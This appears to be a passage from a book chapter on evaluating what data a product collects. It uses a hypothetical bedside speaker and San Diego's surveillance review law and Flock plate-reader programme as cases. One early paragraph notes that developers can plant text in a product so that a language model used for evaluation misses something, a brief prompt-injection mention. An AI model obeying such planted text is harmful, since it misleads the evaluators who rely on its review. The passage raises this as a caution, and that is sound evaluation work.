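Language models can analyse less formal descriptions of data collection. In *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*, first released in 2024, Evin Jaff, Umar Iqbal and colleagues examined nearly 120,000 customised versions of ChatGPT. Some used "actions", which connect the chatbot to an outside service and describe in ordinary language the data that service requests. The researchers used a language model to classify the requested data and check whether each service's privacy policy mentioned it. Only about 6% of the actions clearly disclosed what they collected.

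In January 2026 Yi Liu and colleagues used a similar combination of code analysis and language models to examine "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. Their tool, SkillScan, found at least one security weakness in about a quarter of some 31,000 skills. A weakness doesn't prove bad intent, and the researchers thought only about 5% of the skills showed strong signs of malice. Using language models also creates a new problem for evaluators, because a developer can plant text in a product that causes the model to miss something.

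### What code, live tests and servers can reveal

An evaluator of the bedside speaker could examine its code, watch it run or inspect the company's servers.

| Method | What it could find in the speaker | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | A dormant breathing model, or instructions to upload its results | Code the speaker downloads later, and anything that happens on a server |
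| Testing the running product | How often it sends data, where and how much | Functions that need a trigger the tester didn't think of |
| Inspecting the servers | How long the company keeps bedtimes, who looks at them and what models analyse them | Copies that other companies hold, and changes made after the visit |

Code analysis can find a function before anyone has used it, as it did with Meta's NameTag. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour, as the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953. Practical tools therefore miss some cases or raise false alarms. Makers can also encrypt a device's software so that outsiders can't read it.

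Live tests avoid some of this because the evaluator needs only the product and its traffic. Experiments that block a device's connections have shown which ones its functions need. But a product can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution until they ended. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads. An evaluator should likewise test the speaker in a real bedroom for some weeks, with different people using the bed.

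An evaluator who could inspect the company's servers could answer the questions that matter most to the speaker's owner, but this requires the company's consent or legal authority. Even a city that pays for a product may not get this access, as San Diego found.

### San Diego's review law

After the dispute over its first streetlight cameras, San Diego passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022. It covers tools such as plate readers, gunshot detectors and devices that imitate mobile-phone masts (Wray, 2022, *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*). A department that wants to use one must write an impact report on the technology and its risks, write a policy setting the rules for its use, and hold a public meeting for each council district affected. A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board then has 90 days to advise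 the council, which makes the decision.

San Diego's city council may approve a technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs, it safeguards civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026) explains that the impact report must cover alternatives, other cities' experience, outside companies that handle the data, and anything AI might infer from it. Departments need new approval to use the technology for a new purpose or in a new place. Their yearly list of upgrades must include those the supplier made on its own initiative, and the board tells them that leaving such changes unmonitored is "no longer acceptable practice".

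This covers much of the five-step procedure. The main difference is that the guide bases its assessment of harm on the proposed use policy. Departments therefore look more at what would happen if everyone followed the rules than at what someone could do with the equipment by ignoring them.

The law was first tested in March 2023, when the police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers. They couldn't turn the old cameras back on, because about three-quarters had failed. They held nine public meetings in a week. Seth Hall of the TRUST SD Coalition, which had campaigned against the first cameras, praised the city for consulting people before buying anything (Wray, 2023, *San Diego police bid to reinstate smart streetlights*). Another member, Lilly Irani, complained that the city had announced the meetings only in English and held them during the working day.

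Residents learned far more than the council had in 2016. In their *Surveillance Impact Report*, the San Diego police disclosed that the new units contained sound sensors, which they said would stay off, and that the plate readers could also recognise a car by its make, colour or distinctive marks. They said there would be no face recognition, and that adding it later would require new public meetings. The advertised purpose of the first streetlights was to count traffic. The department's *Surveillance Use Policy* mentions that the new units could also count cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but that the city didn't plan to buy this function.

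Some of the police's assurances were less reliable than the list of parts. The police wrote that the system did not collect information identifying drivers or registered owners. That is true only in a narrow sense, because police can use a plate number to look up the owner in state records. They also wrote that nobody would monitor the streetlights in real time, although the plate readers could alert officers as soon as a wanted car passed. An evaluator who had asked what an officer could do with the data would have noticed both problems.

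The advisory board recommended against the programme that June. In August the council approved the cameras by seven votes to two and the plate readers by six to three, as Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* reports. The city could keep video for 15 days and plate records for 30.

### What the yearly reports left out

The first failure came as soon as San Diego's plate readers went live. The police had an agreement that other agencies would have no access to their records in the system, which Flock Safety ran. But someone left one sharing setting wrong, and from 29 December 2023 to 17 January 2024 other Californian police forces could include San Diego's cameras in their searches. McAndrew (2025), in *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements*, reports 12,914 such searches, though the memo's daily figures add up to 12,814. The total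 exaggerates the exposure, since these searches covered Flock's wider network and San Diego had at most 41 cameras running. According to the minutes of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026), an invited speaker later told the board that sharing was Flock's default and that customers had to restrict it themselves.

An internal audit caught the mistake, and Flock corrected it at once. But the police left it out of the yearly report they submitted in February 2025, and the mistake became public only after somebody made a records request. Tamrat notes in the local newspaper Voice & Viewpoint that the report stated there was no unauthorised access. The police chief, Scott Wahl, called the omission "an honest miss".

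The yearly report disclosed that the police had shared license plate data with federal agencies, including the FBI and Customs and Border Protection. The police said they shared it for criminal cases unrelated to immigration. A California law forbids such sharing regardless of the reason, and the department stopped it in spring 2025. The advisory board had asked the police to make their policy comply with that law, so this is probably the clearest case of the review changing what they did.

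In November 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board advised the city council to stop using the plate readers until the police corrected their reporting. The board's memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), explains how little the city could check. Flock stored the data on Amazon's servers. The access logs probably covered only San Diego's portion of the system, so the city had "no practical independent way" to confirm that nobody else had gained access. An outside auditor had examined Flock's security, but not under the privacy section of the auditing standard. The city had no paid privacy staff, and apparently nobody there was reading the audits.

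The board's remedy was to require Flock to sign a yearly statement that it had followed the rules. The board could not use the statement to check what was on the servers, but it would be easier to punish Flock if it later lied.

A council committee unanimously rejected the advice a week later. On 9 December the full council voted five to three to renew the plate readers, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025). It added safeguards, including weekly audits in place of quarterly ones. The police credited the plate readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests. The board had pointed out that such totals mean little without a comparison. For example, it wanted to know how many murders the city had in the period when the readers helped with 11 murder investigations.

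### How the council ended the programme

In November 2026, McWhinney (2026) revealed in *San Diego Police used Flock to surveil officers, domestic violence victim* that police officials had used Flock's plate readers during an internal investigation. They suspected an officer of having a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim and tracked both people's movements.

This misuse involved no hidden function, because a plate reader lets anyone with a login find out where a car has been. By March 2025 the police had authorised 1,146 people to use the system. An evaluator could have noted on the first day that an official might use it to follow a colleague or a victim, that this would take a few seconds, and that only someone who checked the logs would see it.

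A 2025 police order required each unit to audit at least ten uses of its technology every quarter, which was a weak check. If officers made 5,000 searches in a quarter, a random sample of ten would have a 1 in 500 chance of including any particular search. Sampling ten every week would raise the chance to about 1 in 38.

The story was one of several reasons the programme ended. Councilman Stephen Whitburn had withdrawn his support in October because immigrant families feared that the data would help federal agents find them. The local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union had sued in September. But the review law gave the council a yearly chance to cancel the programme, and the council president moved the December hearing forward. On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to stop, with two members absent, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026),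 local news coverage reposted by PANA, an immigrant-rights group that had campaigned against the cameras. The decision also covered the streetlight cameras (Hindmon and Rusch, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, 2026).

This shutdown went much better than the one in 2020. By noon the next day, only two administrators could still use the system. That Friday, Flock confirmed it had disconnected its service, and the city was arranging for Flock to erase everything that wasn't already evidence. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) reports that Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras, will remove them at no charge.

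Under the review law, the public learned about the equipment before the city bought it, and the council could regularly reconsider its decision. But the law didn't require the council to follow expert advice, and its reviews didn't find either of the main failures, which came to public attention through a records request and a journalist.

Departments also decide whether a tool counts as surveillance technology. In May 2026, Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* reported that the board had not known about a police contract for Flock Nova, a product that searches police records from several systems together. A reviewer trying to find everything a product can do would want to see such a combination. Yet the council had narrowed the law in 2024 to exempt many databases and city staff on federal task forces.

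### Too many combinations and too many pages

An evaluator can't consider every combination of a product's functions, but can work backwards from the harm. To follow or expose someone, a person generally needs a sensor, a way to connect its data to a name, and someone to receive the result. The bedside speaker has three sensors, two ways to identify someone (the account and the voice) and five interested parties in the table above. An evaluator can examine the resulting 30 chains in an afternoon. The method can still miss a harm that the evaluator didn't think of, so it helps to ask others, such as people who have been stalked, what they would worry about.

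Long reports are also a problem. San Diego's law originally gave departments a year to get their existing tools approved, but more than 300 tools needed review. According to StateScoop, the council moved the deadline from 2023 to September 2026. By early 2024 only the streetlight system had completed the process, which took eight months, The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reports. Minutes from the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) show that in April 2026 the board reviewed an armoured track loader and postponed its discussion of yearly reports on 54 police technologies. It expected to receive at least 24 more technologies by September.

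A volunteer with 54 reports to read will not give the plate readers enough time. The law partly accounts for this by having the board rank existing tools by their potential impact. An evaluator can do the same within a report by putting the easiest, least visible and most harmful actions on the first page. For the speaker, the first page would cover the breathing update and Ben's view of the bed, and the light sensor would go in an appendix. The board also asked the police to keep their description of what the plate readers do separate from their arguments for them, which would make any report shorter.

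### Updates and servers beyond an evaluator's reach

If a company updated its speaker every month and a review took eight months, as San Diego's first one did, the speaker would have changed eight times by the time the review was finished. Faster reviews would help, but an evaluator can't review future updates.

A better answer is to limit what updates may do. The company could promise in its sales contract that the radar will only ever report "occupied" or "empty", and make that promise binding on any later owner of the business. It could also build the limit into the speaker. Devices commonly check a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, before they accept new software. The speaker could require a second signature, from an independent reviewer, for any update to the software that controls the radar. The company could still update the music player without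 the reviewer's approval.

Banning all updates would be worse than the problem, because the speaker would keep every security hole it was sold with. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which is due to apply in full from December 2027, requires makers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. An owner could then install a security fix while refusing a new function such as a sleep diary.

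Servers are harder to limit, because an outsider can't see when a company runs a new model on old data. To address this, Apple publishes the software for the servers that handle its harder AI requests, and an iPhone is designed to send data only to a server verified to be running a published version. Researchers can examine the software, but they still have to find any flaws in it and trust the hardware. Few companies offer anything similar, and the method doesn't suit a business that wants to keep the data. Where it is unavailable, a regulator needs the power to inspect servers and logs without warning.

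### Hardware that cannot sense

The surest way to limit what a product can collect is to leave the sensor out. San Diego's reviewers knew that the new streetlights contained sound sensors, and the city's only protection was an agreement not to activate them. If the city had insisted on units without sound sensors, nobody would have had to trust Ubicquia, the police or a future council to keep them off.

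The bedside speaker doesn't need radar to stop the alarm when someone gets up. A switch under the mattress that closes under a person's weight could do this, and no update could make it measure breathing. It would have to be only a switch, since a sensor that measured weight could show that two people were in the bed, as the sensors in the care home could.

Leaving out a part may not remove a capability, because other parts may be able to do the same job. The Echo could detect movement without a separate motion sensor, so an evaluator who found no radar in the bedside speaker would still have to check whether it could detect movement with sound. A switch that cuts power to the microphones would prevent this, provided it physically breaks the circuit rather than sending a request to the software.

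Removing hardware has drawbacks. Someone has to fit the switch under the mattress, and it wouldn't detect an elderly owner's fall beside the bed, which a radar might. Removing the camera from a blind person's glasses is hardly an option, because the wearer needs it to read a letter. An evaluator of the glasses would have to concentrate on where the pictures go and what the glasses could do with them after the next update.
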